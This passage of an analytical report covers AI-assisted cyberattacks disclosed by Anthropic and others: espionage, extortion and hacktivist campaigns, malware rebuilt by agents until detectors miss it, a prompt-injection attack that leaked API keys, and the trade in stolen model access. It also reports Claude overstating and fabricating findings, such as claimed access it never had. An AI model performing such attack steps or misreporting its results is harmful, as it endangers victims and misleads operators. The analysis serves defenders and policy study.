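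The report gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and, after the operator agreed, using it to get in and look around. The operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading the findings and approving the exploitation. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, extracting account details, creating a hidden account for later access, and downloading and sorting the results. The operator spent 5 to 20 minutes at the end, so nobody was approving each action inside the network.

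In its blog post on the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Wall Street Journal that an operator would tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure of something that looked wrong.

The spies behind GTG-1002 kept some decisions that the extortionist behind GTG-2002 left to Claude. The extortionist was more involved in directing the attacks, but let Claude choose which data to steal and propose ransoms. The spies automated much more of the technical work, but people still chose the targets and had the final say over the stolen data. This makes sense for espionage, because a target's value depends on what a government wants to know, which a model can't learn by scanning the internet. An extortionist can target almost any organisation that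 has money and information it wants to keep private.

### What the 80 to 90 percent figure measures

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic hasn't been consistent about what this is a percentage of. In the full report, Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical operations" and puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the blog post, Anthropic describes it as a share of "the campaign". IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports testimony by Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, who described it as a share of the human tasks an attack requires.

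Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but published no formula. The estimate is probably best read as a rough share of the hands-on activity that Anthropic could see. Work done elsewhere, such as writing the harness or studying stolen documents after the handover, would have left little trace in Anthropic's records.

The figure doesn't seem to be a share of time. In the two timed examples, the operator's minutes come to between about 1% and 14% of the combined total:

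lowest: 2 minutes / (2 minutes + 4 hours) = 0.8%

highest: 10 minutes / (10 minutes + 1 hour) = 14%

The database example gives nearly the same range, 1.4% to 14%. Claude's share of the time would therefore have been 86% to 99%, somewhat more than Anthropic claims for the campaign. Either Anthropic's estimate includes human work that the examples leave out, or it measures something other than hours.

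A share of actions isn't a share of difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 1,000 actions, of which Claude performs 900. If 850 of those are probes that an ordinary scanner could have sent, only 50 replaced anything a skilled person would have done. The 100 actions left to people might include choosing the victim and recognising that a promising result is false. And if Claude sent twice as many probes and found nothing more, its share would rise from 90% to about 95%. Speed inflates the figure in the same way. At its peak, the campaign produced several requests per second, which no human could match but any scanning program can. (Anthropic's blog post originally said thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected it the next day.)

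The figure also doesn't measure how much of the operators' time the model saved. Four hours of work by Claude might replace two days of a specialist's labour, or 20 minutes of setting up a script that then runs by itself. Klein gave a more useful estimate in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, where he estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If AI had taken over 80 to 90 percent of the human labour, and the operators had spent no time on that part, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of between 5x and 10x. One person doing the work of ten would be at the top of that range. But Klein didn't explain how he arrived at ten, and he was describing the work of running the attacks after the group had built the harness.

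People built the harness, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system. They only have to build it once, so the time it saves overall depends on how many targets they use it on. As an invented example, say a harness takes 600 hours to build and cuts an operator's work on each target from 100 hours to 15. A group with one target would spend 615 hours instead of 100, and would only start to save time with the eighth target. With 30 targets, it would spend 1,050 hours instead of 3,000, a speed-up of 2.9x, even though the work on each target takes less than a sixth as long. Any group in GTG-1002's position would face the same trade-off. Attackers with few targets gain little from building their own harness, but would gain a good deal from using one that somebody else had built.

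### Invented findings and the cost of checking them

Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally fabricated them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported access to an internal system it hadn't entered, which was why people had to review its work.

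An operator can't tell in advance which claims are false, so the time needed for checking depends on the total number of claims, not just the number of false ones. Anthropic says the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, but it doesn't publish an error rate or the hours they spent. The review times in its two examples add up to between 7 and 30 minutes. If Claude reported 40 findings at one target and each took 15 minutes to verify, checking alone would take ten hours. The operators either had far fewer findings to check, checked them less thoroughly, or spent time that the examples don't include.

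Some checks are easy to automate, such as whether a password opens an account. GTG-1002's harness tested exploits by having the attacked system send a signal back, so confirming that an exploit worked didn't depend on Claude's report. It is harder to check whether a document is secret, or whether a database matters to an intelligence service, because that requires knowing what is already public and what the service wants.

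Because of these errors, the operation still needed skilled people, although probably fewer of them. A beginner with the same harness might have believed the false reports, or wasted days trying to use access that didn't exist. Anthropic calls the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but also says that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks on this scale. The GTG-1002 case is weak evidence for the second claim, because the group was well resourced and had people who could build the harness and judge the results.

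### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers reacted to the GTG-1002 report with irritation. Their most concrete complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or digital fingerprints of files that defenders can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in it that a defender could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects similar criticism from a consultant known as Kostas T and an offensive-security specialist known as djnn. djnn pointed out that readers could verify very little and that the report lacked even the usual ATT&CK mapping. By contrast, the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in its report on a Chinese group that it believed was using language models.

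Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had agreements. That may have helped those organisations defend themselves, but it didn't let anyone else check the story. Anthropic has since disclosed more. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a summary of GTG-1002's ATT&CK profile, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for at least one other espionage case, whose methods Microsoft had also described in July. This makes Anthropic's case reports in general harder to dismiss, but it doesn't confirm GTG-1002. The public evidence for that case still comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which has not named the victims.

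Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. The security professional Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The distrust had some precedent. In 2024, according to The Stack, Anthropic's security chief praised a Claude model for finding a complex vulnerability that, on inspection, the model appeared to have made up.

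Anthropic benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and that defenders need them, and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. (LeCun's employer had an interest too, as a leading publisher of open models.) But the report also contains much that is unflattering, such as the failure of the safeguards, the invented findings and the small number of successes. A vendor's interest is a good reason to distrust claims that are both flattering and impossible to check, such as the 80 to 90 percent figure, which no outsider has been able to reproduce.

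The extortionist in the August report had already got Claude Code to work inside victims' networks, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of actor it investigated. These findings count against an objection reported by heise online from Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model when other users couldn't.

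In response to the attribution to China, the Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group that wanted secrecy would build something in-house, and suggested that this one wanted Washington to notice. As evidence for the attribution, Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and activity during office hours, with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. He said he couldn't disclose everything. China's embassy in Washington responded in general terms that tracing cyberattacks is complex and that China opposes them.

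The choice of an American model is less strange than these critics thought. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all caught Chinese state groups using American models, and in the espionage case from 2026, suspected Russian state hackers used Claude. The attribution may well be right, but the public can't test it, because working hours are easy to imitate and the stronger evidence remains private.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had already written in its original report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, but it argues that the advance was in coordinating these tools. If so, AI could have saved the group a lot of labour even without new techniques, and the lack of them suggests that tools had not been its bottleneck. Card added that attackers already defeat most organisations with simple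 scripts, because the victims use bad passwords and don't install updates. AI may not make attacks on such victims much more likely to succeed, but it could still let one operator attack more of them.

The low number of successes is equally hard to interpret because nobody knows what this group would have achieved by hand. Four breaches among 30 targets would be a success rate of about 13%. If the group could have attacked only six of these organisations by hand and breached 30% of them, it would have had about two victims, so AI would have doubled that number despite the lower success rate. But if a team without AI would have breached the same four, AI saved some labour and gave the group no extra access. Saade asked whether the advantages in speed and scale were enough to make attackers choose language models over other kinds of automation, given the models' limitations.

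Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done as well. She also asked how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's output was. Her questions remain open, and the ATT&CK profile from 2026 can't be used to answer them, because a technique gets the same entry whether a model, a script or a person carries it out.

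## Anthropic's 2026 case reports and the theft of model access

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had described only a few attackers who let a model do much of the intrusion work. In September 2026, it reported on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, Claude executed actions or orchestrated several steps. The attackers in three of these cases were a Russian espionage group, criminals linked to a data-extortion collective, and a lone political activist. Other cases involved the theft of access to AI models, which might mean access has become a bottleneck.

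### Russian spies and self-repairing malware

Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 agrees with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Anthropic found that the group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was particularly interested in military drones.

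Claude took part in every step after the choice of targets. During reconnaissance, it identified victims' email and remote-access systems and built lists of people to phish. Automated workflows then registered web domains, set up servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operators intervened mostly to edit the workflows' written instructions. Once the group had access, Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through networks under an operator's direction. It also extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without an operator's involvement.

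The group exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records held by a government agency in North Africa, as well as registry entries for more than half a million companies.

The most unusual part of the operation was how it maintained its malware. Once security companies recognise a piece of malware, the attacker has to change it, test it and send it out again, so detection is one way defenders can make more work for attackers. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it, then placed it on servers ready for use.

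Suppose, with invented numbers, that security products catch a group's malware twice a month, and a programmer needs a 40-hour week to repair it each time. Upkeep then takes 80 hours a month, and the group can't use the tool for about two weeks out of four. If agents rebuild it overnight and the programmer spends two hours checking each result, upkeep takes four hours a month and the group can use the tool again the next day. A state service can probably afford the extra programmer, so it may value the two regained weeks more than the saved wages.

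Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders. It doesn't publish how often the agents rebuilt anything, how long a rebuild took, or how long the new version went unnoticed. Rebuilding also works only against products that recognise the malware itself. Defenders can still notice a strange login or a bulk mailbox export.

### Extortionists who left the details to the model

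GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victims pay. Most GTG-50014 intrusions started with an exposed or lost credential.

One French-speaking operator had ten rented cloud machines download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A parallel system collected access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code. The two systems supplied the first access for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic connects to this operator. A search of this size requires automation, but ordinary software can do it, and the operator used an existing open-source scanner. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the system Claude built or ran, so the credentials may have come mainly from conventional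 automation.

Claude's role is clearer after the break-in. An operator would give it a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential could open. Claude then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and continued until it had finished. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems and left the specifics to the model. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud in about three hours.

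Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

The token and customer totals depend heavily on how much the victim kept in one place. The login tokens came from a store of active sessions, and once an attacker has found such a store, copying 2,100 entries takes little more effort than copying 21. The 200 customers all had their data with one provider. The three-hour takeover is better evidence of saved labour, because it required learning how an unfamiliar cloud was set up and finding a way to higher privileges. But Anthropic doesn't say how long a skilled person would take to do the same job with ordinary tools.

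The affiliates stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider and put the data on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic doesn't report that any victim paid. (One attacker did claim to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims through their bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws.)

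### One activist and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause), used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had internal access to at least 14 of them.

The hacktivist, GTG-50029, managed a team of AI agents that studied websites before and after login, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. GTG-1002's operators had built their own harness, but GTG-50029 drew on publicly available offensive agent frameworks such as PentAGI. This left the hacktivist with little to build, so the work didn't require many targets to be worthwhile.

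The hacktivist's methods of breaking in included an exploit, developed with Claude's help, for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. The exploit worked on at least four websites. Agents also used an exposed search function on a platform for managing political campaigns to take about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also compromised a media outlet's website, collected details of thousands of visitors' browsers and looked for the editors' logins.

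The hacktivist used AI to build a search engine for all this material, an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases plus tens of millions of rows from other people's leaks. Visitors to its dark-web pages could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The harm to those people comes mainly from having their politics and personal details published together, so a fairly simple break-in can cause it.

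The table shows how the work was divided in the three operations. Anthropic mostly describes the human part for all its cases together, so the first and last rows are based partly on that general description.

| Attack step | GTG-20006, spies | GTG-50014, extortionists | GTG-50029, hacktivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People decided on each target | People set broad goals | The hacktivist decided |
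| Reconnaissance | Claude identified systems and people to phish | Automated searches for exposed credentials, with Claude's share unclear | Agents studied websites and code |
| Building tools | Claude built phishing tools and rebuilt detected malware | Claude wrote scripts as it went | Claude helped write an exploit and a search engine |
| First access | Automated workflows sent the phishing emails | Mostly exposed or stolen credentials | The exploit and exposed services |
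| Work inside | Claude ran commands under direction | Claude explored, ran scripts and repeated | Agents continued reconnaissance after login |
| Collecting data | Claude extracted and sorted data, partly on a schedule | Agents did nearly all of it in one theft | Agents extracted records |
| Using the results | People reviewed what Claude had taken | People extorted victims and sold data | The hacktivist published the data |

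### Has the gap between states and individuals closed?

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. The spies, the extortionists and the hacktivist all attacked many victims with similar methods, which Anthropic believes would have taken teams of skilled people even a year earlier. It argues that such actors now differ more in intent than in sophistication. News coverage repeated the conclusion, as in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

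Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money. It adds that more autonomous attacks were not necessarily more severe, since people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. It also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the hacking cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". The WordPress flaw was new, but it gave the hacktivist a familiar kind of access.

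Cheaper attacks could still do a lot of damage. Anthropic expects attackers to go after victims who used to be more trouble than they were worth. For a criminal, an attack is worthwhile if:

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small firm would pay $50,000 and an attack on it has a 10% chance of success. The expected income is $5,000. If the labour costs $8,000, the criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, the criminal makes an average of $3,000 per attempt. The firm is now worth attacking even though it is no richer or easier to breach, and there are many small firms.

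The three cases don't show this, because ministries, airlines and political parties were attractive targets long before AI. Better evidence would be a criminal attacking hundreds of small firms that nobody had bothered with before.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the gap has closed. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel ones, and says they aren't typical misuse. It also has no comparison with similar attackers working without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for exposed credentials and extorted companies before they had capable models. ShinyHunters was also known for large thefts. So an affiliate should be compared with an experienced data thief, who would have stolen something without AI. It is even harder to say what the hacktivist could have done without it. Anthropic judged that the ransomware seller GTG-5004 depended on Claude,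 but makes no such judgment about the hacktivist.

AI also helps states, so an individual can improve a lot without catching up. Suppose that without AI, a state service could run 50 campaigns a year and an individual could run one. If AI raises these numbers to 100 and ten, the state goes from running 50 times as many campaigns as the individual to running ten times as many, but the difference grows from 49 campaigns to 90.

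The operations also differed in quality. GTG-20006 compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach guests' phones and laptops, and it combined their data with hotel records to identify people connected to Ukraine. Its tools included a chain of exploits for iPhones. The hacktivist mostly attacked publicly accessible websites and services. Both had AI agents, but access to a particular official's phone is probably much harder to get than access to a party's website. Because some targets are harder than others, the hacktivist's success rate of at least 33%, compared with about 13% for GTG-1002, doesn't mean that the hacktivist was the better attacker.

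The claim about labour is more convincing than the claim about equality. One person ran agents against dozens of organisations, extracted their data and built a searchable database from it. Even a skilled programmer would probably have needed much longer to do this without AI. The extortionists apparently didn't understand their victims' systems, which suggests that Claude supplied some knowledge as well as saving time. But these are inferences from what the attackers did with AI, and they don't show how much it helped.

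### Stealing models to attack with

Attackers who rely on a model need continued access to it, but heavy use costs money, developers close accounts, and some models aren't for sale. Any of these could be a bottleneck, and what attackers steal may indicate which ones matter to them.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, used to break into hotel-booking and financial platforms. In one intrusion it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. According to Anthropic, it then began targeting the AI industry. It inserted malicious instructions into the automated test environment of a company that sells AI products, which caused the environment to reveal its credentials. These included API keys for models from several developers. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a paid model.

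GTG-50020 immediately switched to the stolen keys to run its own attacks. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes for each target. Its stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen ways to get it and all failed.

This is the clearest evidence that an attacker considered a better model worth a campaign of its own. However, the attacker may have wanted the model to use, to sell or to show off. It is also unclear whether not having the model was holding the attacker back, because the models it already had were good enough to attack seven or eight companies a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty companies the attacker breached, so a stronger model might have raised the success rate.

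The actor also had its own keys before it took the victim's. ShinyHunters affiliates moved their work onto victims' keys during intrusions, and used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. These attackers already had access to the models, so the stolen keys may have let them do more or may only have saved them money. But the hacktivist GTG-50029 worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so access could well have been a constraint for it.

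GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminal group, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. The scheme depended on people wanting discounted access to Claude in particular, but customers who didn't notice the substitution may not have needed Claude for what they were doing.

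### What stolen access costs

LLMjacking, or running models on stolen access, is older than these cases. The security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described attackers who wanted free access for personal use and others who sold access to people in sanctioned countries or people banned by a model's developer.

By 2026, the theft of model access had become an organised trade. In November, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described incidents that Mandiant had handled during the year. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that in some cases the total reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. Some criminals broke into companies, and others ran "LLM Mixers", services that pool and resell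 stolen access. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told journalists his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year.

The victims' bills are a poor measure of what the criminals gained. Jet Night, one of the resellers, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Somebody supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came close to $1 million. Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much:

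$1,000,000 / $60 = 16,667

The bill records what the victim would have paid at full price. Customers who pay a small flat fee have little reason to economise, and many wouldn't have bought as much computing at the normal rate.

### What the prices suggest

Prices are a better clue to scarcity. In September, Google reported many more buyers and sellers of AI accounts on the criminal forums it watches. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the average price of an account had more than doubled during 2026. It attributes the rise to the cost of powerful models, which it says had become attackers' biggest problem. Because prices rose even as the number of sellers grew, demand probably grew faster than supply.

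An average price can also rise because the mix of goods sold has changed. Collier said that nobody on criminal forums pays much for a private AI account, but that a company account does fetch money. Suppose private accounts cost $10 and company accounts cost $100. If nine out of ten sales are private accounts, the average price is $19. If the private share falls to six out of ten, the average rises to $46, even though neither kind of account has become more expensive.

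Kasada, a company that sells protection against bots, found an even steeper rise in sales. On the criminal markets it monitors, the average number of paid AI accounts sold per day went from six to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed roughly flat. The increase is hard to interpret because it started from such a small base. It could come from a surge in demand or from one new shop with a large stock, and it doesn't measure how many buyers were hackers.

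Stolen access was still cheap, regardless of what had happened to the average. In January, Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* described a marketplace that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that by November, LLM Mixers were charging between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text developers use to meter usage. *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, in which the Chinese journalist 龙 relays a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, puts the largest discounts at 97%.

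Florêncio and Herley inferred from the low prices of stolen bank passwords that passwords were plentiful and money mules were scarce. By the same reasoning, an offer of model access at 3% of the normal price suggests that stolen access is plentiful and that something else limits what buyers can do with it.

But a low price also reflects the risk that the access will stop working. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Some sellers promise free replacement credentials if a developer closes the first account. This guarantee suggests that closures make access less reliable, but it also lets sellers spread the risk over many customers.

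Whether the normal price would stop an attacker depends on the attacker's income. Even $100,000 of model use would be less than 7% of the $1.5 million that GTG-50020 sought for one victim's data. An extortionist who is occasionally paid could afford that much, but a hacktivist who earns nothing from the attacks probably couldn't.

Free access also helps only until the attacker runs out of something else. Suppose an attacker can spend $10,000 a month and each target uses $500 of model time, so the budget covers 20 targets. Stolen keys remove that limit, but if the attacker has time to review results from only 30 targets a month, review time becomes the bottleneck and the total rises only from 20 to 30.

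### Resale and cover

Many people who steal access to AI models never use the models themselves. In a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* explains that many of the requests appeared to come from customers whose traffic the thief was passing through the stolen account. The thief wanted income, and the customers could have been hackers, programmers or people who didn't want to pay the provider.

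Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6780, a criminal group, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google also expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers, because it is so lucrative. Thieves can profit from selling access whatever the buyers use it for, so the size of the trade is weak evidence about what limits cyberattacks unless someone can establish how much of the access goes to people carrying out attacks.

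TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that some intruders used stolen access to run their own AI agents. ITmedia describes another incident, in which an intruder built an AI system inside a victim's cloud account. The intruder switched on a paid Gemini service, requested more graphics processors and had the system work on the victim's data, all at the victim's expense. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that Sysdig found attackers using a model on someone else's unprotected server to power an automated attack tool. The attackers were still testing the tool, and Sysdig saw no attack on a third party.

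An attacker with plenty of money might still prefer a stolen key, because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic lists this cover as one of three benefits of stolen AI credentials, along with resale value and free computing. GTG-50029, for example, mixed its requests with those of the keys' real owners. Such cover could ease the access problem in a way that a bigger budget wouldn't, because the attacker might not have to replace closed accounts.

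UNC6508, an alleged Chinese espionage group, probably went further. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group is suspected of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside clouds it had compromised, where no AI developer could see its prompts. If it had only wanted the most capable model, an account or stolen key for a commercial one would have been a more obvious choice. The group apparently valued privacy enough to do the extra work, though it may also have wanted free use of the victims' computers.

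Buyers of cheap access still need the skill to use it well. Sophos' *ai in the underground curiosity claims and concerns* found API keys for sale on criminal forums, but also users asking each other for help with everything from basic setup to practical technique. For these users, not knowing how to turn a model into a working attack may be a tighter bottleneck than the price of a key. The public offensive agent frameworks that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used could ease that bottleneck if buyers can set them up.

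A sudden loss of access to models would be a good test of whether access limits attacks. Access would have been limiting Jet Night's customers if their attacks fell during its outages and recovered afterwards, but not if they switched to another reseller within an hour or carried on by hand at the same pace. Investigators would need to match the outages with activity in victims' networks, which the published accounts don't do.

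### Models that the hackers did not use

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos-class models. All the attackers in its hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic cites safeguards that greatly reduce the newer models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. GTG-50020's failed search for a pre-release model is consistent with attackers wanting models they couldn't get.

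The safeguards may well have worked, but the attackers may also have had little need for these models. GTG-20006 stole drone technology and GTG-50029 got into at least 14 organisations without using these models. Anthropic did find one case of outsiders misusing them for illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. Distillation requires access to the model but not help with hacking, so safeguards against cyberattacks wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

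The finding also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. Stolen keys make detection harder, because an attacker's requests arrive through a real customer's account. If some attackers got past the safeguards this way, they would be missing from the count.

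## Counts of attack steps across many misuse cases

Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were unusual, so they can't show which attack steps people usually use AI for. Finding that out requires counts across many attackers, including typical ones. Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 misuse attempts for a study in early 2025, and Anthropic published counts from 832 accounts it had banned in June 2026.

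### Pricing a basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know which parts of an attack AI would have to make cheaper before attackers gained much from it. They proposed pricing a basket of typical attacks as models improve, just as a statistics office measures inflation by pricing a basket of goods every year.

To fill the basket, the researchers used Google's records of people trying to misuse AI, together with data on real breaches. The attempts came from more than 20 countries and covered every phase of an attack, from looking up a published flaw to finding sensitive documents in a large store of files. The researchers chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (swamping a system with traffic), intercepting a connection, zero-day attacks, and two ways of inserting malicious code into websites. They favoured types that were common, did serious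 damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, the basket probably overstates how much AI matters to cyberattacks as a whole.

They then looked for the expensive phases, starting with a list of candidates from Mandiant's breach records. Ten security experts at Google assessed 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, with each expert taking two. For every phase, they estimated the working days and other expenses it would take a Google security expert of median skill to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and applied their 10% threshold for a bottleneck.

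| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as theft or sabotage) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
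| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Building the tools was the most common large expense. At $2,000 a day ($500,000 over about 250 working days), $206,700 would pay for roughly 100 days of work on the tools, compared with 22 days for reconnaissance. The high average for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign in which hackers hid malware in a software update. Without that case, the average falls to $16,500.

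These are the costs of repeating some of the most damaging attacks since 2010. An ordinary gang can rent malware and doesn't need anything like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It would also probably find exploitation much harder than a Google expert does. Lateral movement isn't a separate phase among the seven, so the table doesn't show whether that step was expensive.

Rodriguez and colleagues argued that the main danger was AI sharply reducing the time or expertise needed for difficult work, such as the months of research behind a zero-day. They expected the models of the time to increase the speed and scale of attacks but not to produce breakthroughs. They also thought that model tests focused too much on exploitation and too little on reconnaissance, hiding from defenders and keeping access.

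Their model results are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of 50. It succeeded in 40% of the tests of staying hidden but only about 6% of those involving exploits. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues were describing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. The cost estimates are less dated because they describe attacks without AI.

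### What Anthropic counted

DeepMind's paper gives examples of misuse in each phase but doesn't count them across phases. The study by Guru and colleagues does, using accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had left enough detail to analyse. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, across all 14 tactics.

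| Use of Claude | Share of accounts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of defence evasion | 84.4% | More than 8.7% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) | Not given |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% | Not given |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% | Not given |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) | 0.7% |
| Privilege escalation | Not given separately | 2.4% |
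| Exfiltration | Not given | 2.8% |
| Impact | Not given separately | 2.8% |
| The last four rows together | Not given | 8.7% |

An observation seems to be one technique seen in one account, since 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. If so, an account whose user asked a single question about lateral movement counts the same as one whose user spent a month moving through networks with Claude.

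The shares of observations also depend on how finely ATT&CK divides each tactic. It lists 64 techniques for defence evasion, including those for mobile phones, but only nine for lateral movement in company networks. Someone who tries techniques from every tactic will therefore generate more observations of evasion. The shares of accounts are a better guide, although the 84.4% can't be compared directly with newer counts because MITRE later split the evasion category.

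More seriously, the counts mix writing a tool with using it. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the yearly report on data breaches from the American telecoms company Verizon, analysed 11 months of the same data. It explains that a technique could appear on an account's record either because Claude wrote code for it or because Claude carried it out.

This may be why more than half of the accounts collected data from a local system, which ATT&CK treats as a late step, while so few moved through a network. A program that steals saved passwords collects local data, and its author can have Claude write it months before anyone is attacked. The author has then delegated tool-building, but the count doesn't distinguish this from having a model search a victim's computer. So "late step" describes where a technique belongs in an attack, not necessarily when the attacker used AI.

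### A score that adds instead of multiplying

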